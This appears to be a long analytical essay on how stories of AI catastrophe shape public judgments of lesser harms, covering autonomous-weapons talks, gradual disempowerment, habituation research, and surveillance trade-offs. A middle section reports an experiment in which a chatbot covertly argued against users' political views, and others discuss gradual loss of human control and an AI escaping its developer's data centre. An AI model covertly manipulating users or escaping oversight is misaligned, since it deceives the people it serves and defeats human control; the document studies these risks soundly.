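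The image may also mislead people without contrast, by leading them to ask only whether a human makes the final decision. In Baker's experiment with risk ladders, people felt less threatened by a hazard when it fell below a line marking the need for action. "A human approves every strike" could work like that line, reassuring people who never ask how much the approval involves, though nobody has tested this either.

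### Why campaigners kept the phrase

Many scholars think that film imagery gives the public the wrong idea of what to look for. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020, who complained that popular stories present AI as either a threat or a miracle cure and distract people from what it can currently do. One pointed out that the technology that detects movement in a drone's video feed also helps hospitals with their scans. A person watching for an armed robot would not notice it in either place.

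The interviews are evidence of what experts think the public believes, and the experts may be wrong. When Carpenter and Young let Americans explain their fears of autonomous weapons in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons.

Carpenter reports that, according to people in the movement, campaigners always used the label "killer robots" more to engage the media than to frighten the public, and she thinks it worked. A reader of her post worried that such comic-book language would let opponents belittle the issue. Thirteen years later, the phrase still appears in headlines about the treaty talks, and the UN human rights office used it in the web address of a press release calling for a ban. The phrase clearly helped keep autonomous weapons in the news while governments discussed them, but it is much harder to show that governments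 would have paid less attention without it.

### What the UN talks cover

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to open a path towards an international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (CNA, 2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the decision, which leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

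The best guide to the scope of these talks is a report that a UN group of government experts adopted in September. Aurel Sari examines the group's definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". On an ordinary reading, it excludes software that proposes a target to an officer who then orders the strike.

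Because the definition uses the word "capable", a system would arguably be an autonomous weapon even while an officer approved every shot, if operators could switch off the approval step and let it fire by itself. Sari also argues that, read literally, the definition may cover parts of a network that merely could contribute to an autonomous attack. So the same targeting software might fall under the rules when it feeds data to an autonomous drone but not when it advises an officer.

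The experts knew that human approval can be a formality. An earlier draft, the group's *Rolling text* (2025), called on states to prevent and reduce automation bias as far as possible, but only for autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross did not ask for a wider scope in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the others to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

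Killer-robot imagery may have contributed to this gap, since Blanchard and Bruun call autonomous weapons a "clear, prominent and dramatic example" of military AI. If so, it drew attention away from targeting software, which would not mean that anyone had come to find that software acceptable. The gap could also come from the scope of the talks, which take place under a treaty on conventional weapons and in which the experts' task was to discuss autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun say that governments could add decision support to the existing talks, negotiate on it separately or give it no special treatment, and they recommend that governments consider whether it needs its own process.

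## Harms that grow slowly: manipulation and gradual disempowerment

The UN experts' definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out software that only advises an officer. Similarly, people who take "AI catastrophe" to mean a sudden takeover may not count slowly growing harms, such as a loss of human influence, as catastrophes. This would differ from contrast, in which people consider the lesser harm but find it small.

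### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

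AI could weaken both influences, in roughly these steps:

1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at most work, including work that takes judgement. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that do not.
2. Wages, which have taken about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, shrink. People then have less money to spend and nothing to gain by striking.
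3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from workers. They also automate policing and war, so they depend less on officers and soldiers who might refuse an order.
4. Because companies and governments need people less, they have less reason to serve them.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. For example, companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against limits on replacing workers.
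6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them.

Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to rebel, and each one may do exactly what its owner asked. The closest comparison is the rentier state, which lives off oil or similar revenue. Its rulers need taxpayers less, and its citizens tend to take less part in politics. The link is not automatic, since Norway has both large oil revenues and a healthy democracy.

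Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would move the problem elsewhere. People would depend on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them for revenue.

If AI gradually disempowered people, they could still be richer than today, with less crime and better public services, while machines made nearly all the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses had outbid them. Both scenarios are speculative and require AI to replace people across most of the economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

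### Whether this is a moderate harm

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks, which helps classify gradual disempowerment. A decisive risk would come from an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or does damage humanity could never recover from. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

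Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. Personalised propaganda and deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have got through the blackout, but in this one markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into war.

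Surveillance and manipulation help cause the catastrophe in this story, so it matters whether someone judges a street camera by its effect on passers-by or by the catastrophe it might contribute to. On the second view, the camera's harm is hard to compare with a catastrophe because it may be a small part of one. For this reason, Kasirzadeh objects to treating social and existential risks as separate kinds, and cites Geoffrey Hinton's remark about Timnit Gebru as an example of doing so.

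One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This shows that a crisis can spread fast, but not that recovery would be impossible, and most economies did recover from Covid.

Relative disempowerment is the hardest case to classify. It could happen without a blackout, a collapse or any deaths, but Kulveit and colleagues still count it as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals of its own choosing. Anyone who reserves "existential risk" for extinction would not use the term here. Present-day examples, such as a company letting software choose whom to interview, are at most an early stage. Someone can consistently call that stage moderate and the final one catastrophic.

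### Left out of the category

In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, takes "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. This definition leaves out slow losses. If the public understands the word the same way, that could affect how people respond to gradual disempowerment.

The argument is that people learn what an AI catastrophe is from stories, most of which describe a sudden takeover, and recognise new cases by their resemblance to familiar ones. A slow loss of influence would not resemble any of these stories, so people would not think of it as an AI catastrophe, and it would receive none of the worry, money or laws that they devote to AI catastrophes.

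A town council might hand its planning decisions to an AI system over ten years. If reading about extinction has a contrast effect, a resident who has been doing so would find the change trivial by comparison and rate its severity 4 out of 10 instead of 6. If the effect is categorisation, she would still rate it 6, but she wouldn't think of the planning department when someone asked her to sign a petition against catastrophic AI.

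| Question to people who have read takeover stories | If contrast is at work | If categorisation is at work |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is it for AI to make the council's decisions? | They give a lower rating | Their rating does not change |
| Is this an example of an AI catastrophe? | No clear prediction | More of them say no |
| Should a law on AI catastrophes cover it? | Fewer say yes, because it seems minor | Fewer say yes, because it seems to be a different subject |

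The two problems also call for different remedies, which may conflict. Campaigners can get slow losses counted as AI catastrophes by describing them that way, but the label could also invite the comparison with extinction that makes a slow loss look small.

None of the experiments on AI messages asked people what counts as an AI catastrophe, so the argument rests on plausibility. At least some specialists include slow losses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk. However, it describes a build-up that lasts until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe", and in its example people lose their jobs and cannot afford to survive. That description does not fit well with a future in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence.

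### Manipulation that people do not notice

Manipulation is the slow harm with the best experimental evidence. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered American voters who had used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

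| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95 per cent interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in ratings of the chatbot as trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

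The covert arguments had little effect partly because few people encountered them. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more chances to bring it up. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people the chatbot did reach. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more such chances heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

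Covert manipulation of this kind is therefore a small harm, and it may be close to nothing. A one-point shift could still matter, since it would reverse a referendum that stood at 50.5 to 49.5 per cent. A harm that builds up slowly should grow over time, and Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks. But their study covered one issue over two months, while Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk involves many kinds of harm interacting over years.

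A determined company might shift opinions more than Velez and colleagues did. They told their chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, and they paid people to keep using the chatbot.

Participants barely noticed the covert persuasion. Compared with the other participants, they rated their chatbot about 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale and were slightly less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it just as much. The covert persuasion had a small effect, whereas the large effect in this experiment was easy to notice.

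Covert manipulation is a difficult case for the contrast claim, because people can only find a harm tolerable by comparison if they know about it. If a woman doesn't know that her chatbot is nudging her to support basic income, she has no opinion of the nudging, however much she has read about extinction. Her silence isn't toleration, because she would have to object to the nudging to tolerate it. If a poll found little concern about covert manipulation, a simpler explanation than catastrophe headlines would be that people don't know it is happening to them.

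The experiment does not address the cultural changes that worry Kulveit and colleagues. They describe people who get their news, entertainment and companionship mainly from AI systems, and so have less say in how their culture develops. That could happen even if no company gave its chatbot secret instructions.

### Getting used to it

People may also stop objecting to a harm they know about. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 participants judged a wrong less severely after reading the same description several times. Brady and Effron later used headlines about corporate wrongdoing that seemed to come from different news outlets. In one of their experiments, 1,003 British participants rated how unethical each wrong was, giving an average of 68.65 to wrongs they had already read about and 70.52 to new ones. When the headlines came from different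 social media users, another 807 people gave averages of 72.58 to repeated wrongs and 75.67 to new ones.

Contrary to Brady and Effron's expectation, the effect did not shrink when people imagined their ratings would be public. People's reluctance to downplay a wrong in front of others may therefore offer little protection against habituation.

The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, sent headlines about corporate wrongs to 607 Americans by text message over 15 days. The next day, participants rated how unethical the wrongs were, giving those they had seen before 79.40 out of 100 and new ones 80.85. Repetition seemed to lower the ratings mainly by making people less angry. It also made the headlines, which were all false, seem slightly more believable.

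Each repetition had less effect than the one before. The results imply that each doubling of the number of times someone sees a headline lowers its rating by about 0.55 points, so 16 views lower it by about 2.2 points compared with one. If that pattern continued, a 10-point drop would take about 270,000 views. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to make a serious wrong seem acceptable, though it could matter for people who were already close to indifferent.

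Public anger can offset the effect. When Brady and Effron told participants that a wrong had drawn over a million negative reactions, repetition still dulled their feelings, but they condemned the wrong as much as before. People might likewise go on condemning a surveillance scandal that keeps drawing protests.

Learning that a problem is common can also make it seem less dangerous. Eskreis-Winkler, Tanoue Troncoso Peres and Fishbach tested this in *The Bigger the Problem the Littler* with problems ranging from drunk driving to unvaccinated children. According to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth, people in one experiment estimated how likely a drunk driver was to cause a fatal accident, and their estimates fell after they learned that 4.2 million people drive drunk every month. Kellogg Insight's *Why Big Problems Can Feel Small* (2025) attributes much of the effect to a belief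 that society deals with its bigger problems.

If that is right, a council that announces how many other towns already use face recognition may reassure residents without telling them anything about safety. But the reassurance depends on people assuming their surroundings are safe. The effect disappeared when participants pictured contaminated tap water in a poor community instead of a rich suburb. Stories in which nobody can control AI might weaken the same assumption and so make people less complacent about a widespread AI harm, though nobody seems to have tested this.

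These experiments lasted days at most, except for the text messages, which ran for about two weeks. Evidence over years comes from a study of how people react to unusual weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the United States in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season, but the extra posts stopped after about five years of the same unusual temperatures. People apparently judged what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

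Their mood did not adapt, and their posts on other subjects remained gloomier during extreme temperatures even after five to ten years of them. Moore and colleagues call this a boiling-frog effect, because people stop remarking on conditions that still lower their mood. When they applied the same shifting baseline to a projection of severe warming over this century, they found that Americans would consider the weather cooler than expected in about a quarter of years.

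A shifting baseline could hide almost any amount of disempowerment if it happened slowly enough. Suppose people make all of a country's important decisions, and machines take over another 2 per cent of the total each year. After 30 years, people make 40 per cent. Someone who compares the present with five years earlier sees a fall from 50 to 40 per cent, the same 10-point drop as in the first five years. The weather is an imperfect guide to disempowerment, though, because people can't change it by voting. Moore and colleagues also measured what people talked about, not what they would accept, and people can stop talking about a harm without becoming willing to accept it.

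### When catastrophe stories are common

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 per cent during the series. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, which seems to contradict habituation. Neither warning them nor offering them money for consistent answers prevented this.

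Judgments about harm shifted in the same way. As threatening faces became rare, students began to see milder faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rare, participants rejected ambiguous ones they would have allowed before. On this evidence, a society that gets rid of its worst abuses may object more to the lesser ones that remain.

Feedback may limit how far this applies. People usually miss more targets in visual searches when targets are rare, and Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback on people's answers helps to explain why these results differ from those of the original experiments, which gave no feedback. The original experiments may be the better guide here, because few people find out whether they were right to suspect a chatbot of manipulating them.

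However, catastrophe stories have been growing more common, and Levari and colleagues also tested the effect of an increase. When blue dots became more common, students grew stricter about what they called blue. If takeover stories work like clear cases of dangerous AI, hearing more of them could make people stricter about what counts as dangerous AI, and a council's planning software might no longer qualify. This is the best experimental support for the categorisation argument, but it is limited because only 22 students took part in that version, and they judged dots. People may also distinguish takeover stories from actual takeovers.

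| Finding | Prediction when catastrophe stories become common |
|---|---|
| Repeated wrongs seem less unethical | The catastrophe itself loses some of its force. Views of surveillance change only if people also hear about surveillance repeatedly. |
| Widespread problems seem less dangerous | No direct effect on moderate harms. The stories might weaken false reassurance by making the world seem less safe. |
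| Unusual weather stops being remarkable | No effect. People get used to slow changes whatever stories they hear. |
| Categories narrow as clear cases multiply | People are less likely to count slow losses as dangerous AI. |

Only the last row includes catastrophe stories among the reasons people overlook lesser harms. The first row even suggests a limit to the contrast effect, because an extinction scenario that has become stale may be a less striking comparison.

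People got used to unusual weather and corporate wrongdoing without any catastrophe scenario, so getting used to face recognition would not confirm the critics' claim. To learn whether extinction warnings had contributed, researchers would have to compare people who had lived with the cameras for equally long but had seen different numbers of warnings. Suppose the share of residents who worried about the cameras fell from 60 to 50 per cent among those who followed AI news, and from 60 to 52 per cent among those who did not. Habituation could account for eight points of the drop in both groups, leaving two that the warnings might explain. But people choose what they read, so those two points might reflect other differences between the groups. Researchers could solve that problem by texting catastrophe stories to a randomly chosen half of a group of residents for several months, as Pillai and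 colleagues did with corporate wrongdoing, and texting the other half stories about something else.

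## Accepting surveillance to prevent something worse

Justification differs from habituation in that a person may object to surveillance as strongly as ever but accept it to help prevent a catastrophe. If she is right that it would help, accepting it may be sensible.

### The trade-off in numbers

On this reasoning, she should accept the surveillance if:

Δp × C > S

Surveillance is worth accepting if Δp × C > S, where Δp is the amount by which it reduces the chance of the catastrophe, C is the harm the catastrophe would cause, and S is the harm the surveillance would cause. A contrast effect would lower a reader's estimate of S. Justification instead raises her estimate of Δp if the story shows that surveillance could have stopped the disaster, and her estimate of C if the ending is grimmer.

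Comparing the two sides requires a common unit, such as days of life. Suppose each person would give up a week of life to avoid a year of constant tracking, so S is 7 days. If the average person has 40 years left, extinction would take about 14,600 days from each person. Surveillance that cut the chance of extinction that year by 1 in 1,000 would save each person 14.6 days on average, which is more than 7, so it would be worth accepting. A cut of only 1 in 10,000 would save about a day and a half, so a person should refuse it. The break-even point is a reduction of about 1 in 2,100.

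Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that counting them makes the loss 1,000 times greater.

| Cost of a year's surveillance to each person | Break-even reduction, counting only people alive now | Break-even reduction, counting future people |
|---|---|---|
| A week of life | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 2.1 million |
| Half the year | 1 in 80 | 1 in 80,000 |
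| The whole year | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40,000 |

The bottom row describes surveillance so oppressive that a year under it is worth nothing. Under the trade-off, it is still worth accepting if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 40,000. Nobody can measure such a small change, so a government that claimed one would be hard to refute. Huw Price's rule doesn't help here because it only identifies which risks are too serious to ignore, and a serious risk doesn't justify every remedy.

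However, the formula leaves out the risk that surveillance could help a tyrant take power and keep it. Suppose a lasting tyranny would be half as bad as extinction, and the surveillance raises the chance of one by 1 in 400. That adds about 18 days to the loss from surveillance, for a total of 25, which is more than the 14.6 days gained from a 1-in-1,000 cut in extinction risk. Counting future people does not justify the surveillance, because they would suffer under the tyranny too, so the harms from tyranny and extinction grow together. Preventing an enormous harm therefore justifies almost any measure only if the measure does not carry an enormous risk of its own.

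### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), sets out a detailed argument for surveillance on this scale. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People keep inventing things and cannot un-invent them. Bostrom compares this to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it.
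2. The urn may contain a black ball. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If physics had allowed anyone to build a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, many cities would have been lost.
3. The world as it is could not cope with such an invention. Police cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing an attack, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
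4. Milder remedies are not enough. Secrets leak or other people rediscover them, nobody can confiscate all the glass and batteries, and the threat of punishment does not deter everyone.
5. A general defence would therefore need extremely effective preventive policing, based on surveillance of everyone in real time, along with much stronger global governance.
6. Governments may have to build the system in advance, because the warning could be as short as a few hours or days.

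Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He justifies surveillance directly by the catastrophe it would prevent, presuming that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would want much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

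Bostrom illustrates the fifth step with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. When it detects something suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

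Such a system would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and could not be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose exactly 8,000 try, a single success would end civilisation, and the police have the same independent chance of stopping each one. If they stop 99.9 per cent, the chance that nobody succeeds is about 0.03 per cent. At 99.99 per cent it is 45 per cent, and at 99.999 per cent it is 92 per cent. In this extreme case, face recognition on a few high streets would be practically useless. It would do more good if each attack destroyed one city, since every plot the police stopped would save a city. Someone who cites civilisation-ending attacks to defend ordinary street cameras is therefore using an argument for either far more surveillance or hardly any.

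### Power, false alarms and lock-in

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. People who thought everything they said was being recorded might also stop saying anything provocative.

Others doubt the premises. The post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions whether technological development must continue, and argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. The fewer such people there are, the larger the share of alarms that would be false. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people were plotters and a surveillance system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, officers would have to investigate about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter.

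Watching citizens also does little about dangers that come from governments. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people, so stronger social control could make this danger worse. Likewise, if an AI catastrophe begins when a system escapes from its developer's data centre, cameras worn around everyone's necks would be in the wrong place to detect it.

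Lock-in is the hardest objection to answer, because it concerns mistakes that nobody could later correct. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that a system of compulsory home cameras would be hard to dismantle and too tempting for whoever controlled it later. A world government would be a single point of failure, since people with a bad ideology who captured it might never allow a rival to show a better way. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom's ideas, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) also warned of the downsides of relying too heavily on governance.

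Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the argument gives one reason for surveillance, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and that he has not weighed it against the opposing reasons. The argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system, and he thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

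He also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as running background checks on staff in some biology laboratories and having a small number of closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA. These measures don't require watching the general public.

### Declaring an emergency

The trade-off assumes that people compare harms and benefits. According to securitisation theory, talk of survival can keep people from finishing that comparison. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues, known as the Copenhagen School, developed the theory in the 1990s to describe how a political issue becomes a security issue. Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the nation. Only if an audience accepts the declaration can the government use measures that would be unacceptable in ordinary politics, such as secret orders or detention without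 trial. The process does not depend on how real the danger is.

The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction resembles such a declaration, but it did not ask for emergency powers. Whether AI has been securitised depends on what governments do, citing the risk of extinction, and whether the public lets them.

The public may have little say in whether surveillance expands. Davis, a political scientist who studied American opinion after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, notes that many new police powers came from executive orders or from rule changes that agencies announced quietly in an official gazette. Congress approved others in the USA Patriot Act. The political theorist Russell Hardin writes in *Civil Liberties in the Era of Mass Terrorism* that courts offer less protection than usual during emergencies because they typically go along with the government's policies. Surveillance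 could therefore increase even if a poll found no rise in tolerance of it.

### Watching companies and watching people

Catastrophic risk can justify monitoring both companies and hardware. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Its main purpose is to stop smuggling to China, so the case for it has little to do with extinction.

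The difference matters for the trade-off, because inspecting a few dozen companies barely affects most people. If the burden on each person were as small as losing a minute of life per year, the inspections would be worth having for a reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 21 million. Someone who accepts them because she fears a catastrophe has not become more tolerant of surveillance in the way that worries the critics.

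Some measures fall between regulating companies and surveilling the public. For example, a law might require AI companies to search users' conversations for plans to make a virus. The law would formally regulate companies, but they would have to monitor anyone who uses their chatbots.

Bostrom's comparison of real and easy nuclear weapons suggests that the case for watching people would become stronger if the most dangerous AI models needed far fewer chips. Governments can limit real nuclear weapons partly by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. Similarly, inspectors can concentrate on chips as long as these models require huge numbers of them. If the models could run on a home computer, the chips would be like the glass and batteries used to make bombs in Bostrom's story, and inspectors would have to watch the people who own them.

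### Fear of terrorism and trust in government

Research on other threats gives some idea of how people make this trade. *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) used a national telephone survey conducted between November 2001 and January 2002, shortly after the attacks of 11 September. Interviewers asked 1,488 Americans to choose between civil liberties and security on a series of issues, with no middle option.

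Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reports that 84 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about another attack on the country. Even so, most people refused most of the trades of civil liberties for security.

| Measure | Share taking the position shown |
|---|---|
| Investigating non-violent protesters | 92% opposed |
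| Racial profiling | 82% opposed |
| Searching suspected terrorists without a warrant | 77% opposed |
| Monitoring telephone calls and email | 66% opposed |
| Detaining terrorism suspects indefinitely | 53% opposed |
| A national identity card | 54% in favour |
| Making membership of a terrorist organisation a crime | 71% in favour |

People who were more frightened made more concessions. In *Negative Liberty*, a book based on the same survey and two later rounds, Davis scored each person by the share of eight questions on which they chose civil liberties. The average was 52.7 per cent among people who were very concerned about another attack and 68.5 per cent among those who were not very concerned.

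The effect depended on trust in the government. Among people who did not trust it, the most worried about terrorism defended civil liberties about as firmly as the unworried. Davis estimates that people who felt threatened and always trusted the federal government chose civil liberties 46 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 67 to 72 per cent among those who felt no threat and never trusted it. People who distrust the authorities may expect officials to misuse surveillance, or expect it to do little to reduce the danger. Black Americans were more protective of civil liberties than white Americans, at 67.4 per cent compared with 57.6 per cent.

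The survey cannot prove that fear caused the concessions, since people who care most about security may also worry most about attacks. It does suggest that extinction warnings would do little to persuade people who distrust the government to accept surveillance. A scenario in which nobody in authority can control AI might even reduce people's trust in the government, making them less willing to accept it.

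That trust can also fall quickly. According to a review of Davis's book by the Independent Institute, the share of Americans who trusted their political authorities rose above 60 per cent immediately after the attacks and fell to about 30 per cent by late 2004. Support for civil liberties recovered only slightly, with the proportion choosing them on at least five of the eight questions rising from 61 per cent in the first round to 65 per cent in 2004.

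### Rights in the pandemic

Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries for *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, an average of 77 per cent of people said they were willing to sacrifice civil liberties, ranging from 42 per cent in Japan to 83 per cent in China. People with less education or income were less willing than others in their country.

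In seven of the countries, over 13,000 people took a longer survey that included an experiment. A randomly chosen half saw information about what would happen if the virus spread unchecked, with photographs of overwhelmed hospitals. The researchers used this random assignment to estimate how greater worry about health changes people's views, so the estimates below are not simply the differences between the two groups.

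| Outcome | Estimated effect of greater worry about health |
|---|---|
| Willing to sacrifice their own rights | Up 16 percentage points |
| Support for relaxing democratic rights and procedures | Up 13.8 points |
| Willing to download a contact-tracing app | Up 22.2 points |
| Lives that tracking the sick must save to be worthwhile | Down 11, from 49 |
| Lives that tracking everyone must save to be worthwhile | Down 14, from 55 |

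A separate analysis gave similar results. When deaths in a region rose from one week to the next, people there became more worried and more willing to give up rights. A one-standard-deviation increase in worry raised willingness to weaken privacy protections by 12.9 points.

This looks like strong evidence for justification, and the figures for the app come close to measuring behaviour. The last two rows of the table, which show how many lives people want in return for their privacy (S measured in lives), are harder to interpret. If the photographs had only convinced people that tracking would save more lives, that number should not have changed, but it fell by about a quarter. The photographs may have made privacy seem less important beside a full intensive care ward, which would be a contrast effect, or they may have made each life seem more precious. Alsan and colleagues describe a person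 as giving up a right when the perceived danger passes her threshold for that right, and say they did not try to separate a rise in perceived danger from a fall in the threshold.

In a later experiment, reported in *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, the same researchers told a random subset of 8,206 participants in five Western democracies how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. Those people became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them permanently. So a vivid account of surveillance can reduce people's acceptance of it, just as a vivid account of a disease can increase it.

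Extinction by AI is only a possibility, whereas terrorists had just killed thousands of people and the virus was killing more every day. Bostrom himself suspects that without such unmistakable warnings, the public may never be willing to take extreme measures.

An experiment on AI could separate justification from contrast by varying the stated purpose of police face recognition. Half the participants would read a scenario in which AI helps someone release a virus, and the other half would read something dull. Within each half, some would be told that the police want face recognition to catch people planning such an attack, and others that it is for catching shoplifters. Justification would be the better explanation if the scenario raised acceptance only of face recognition meant to catch attackers, while contrast would be more likely if it raised acceptance of both uses.

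### Asking for too much first

Rejecting an extreme proposal can also make people more willing to accept a smaller one. For example, a minister might propose that every citizen wear a tracking tag, withdraw the plan after an outcry, and then ask for face recognition at railway stations. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique, which Robert Cialdini and his colleagues tested in classic experiments published in 1975.

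In one of these, Cialdini's assistants stopped 72 students at Arizona State University and asked them to take young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. They had first asked some of the students to work with an offender for two hours a week for at least two years, and those students had refused. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, in *Does social psychology persist over half a century* (2021), repeated the experiment with 410 people at the University of Cologne.

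| Request before the zoo trip | Agreed to the trip, 1975 | Agreed to the trip, Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| The two-year commitment, which they refused | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| A similar small request | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| None | 33.3% | 37.9% |

The two main explanations are perceptual contrast and reciprocal concession. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976), in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, describe the first, in which people use the large request as the standard of comparison. In the second, people feel that the person asking has given way and that they should too.

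Cialdini's other experiments favour concession over contrast as the explanation. In one, some students heard the large request described along with the small one, and could agree to either. A quarter agreed to the zoo trip, compared with half of those who had refused the large request and 17 per cent of those who heard only about the trip. With 24 students in each group, the difference between 25 and 17 per cent is two people. In another experiment, one person made the large request and a different person made the small one. Only about a tenth of students agreed, fewer than when nobody had made a large request. Contrast should have worked even with a different person asking, but that person had not conceded anything. Genschow's team did not repeat these comparisons, although Genschow reports in *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time* that further analyses of the Cologne data supported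 reciprocity.

If concession is the right explanation, people may agree to cameras in stations while still thinking them just as harmful as before. Concession also depends on who is asking. If a computer scientist warns of extinction and a police chief later asks for cameras, the police chief has not backed down from a larger request.

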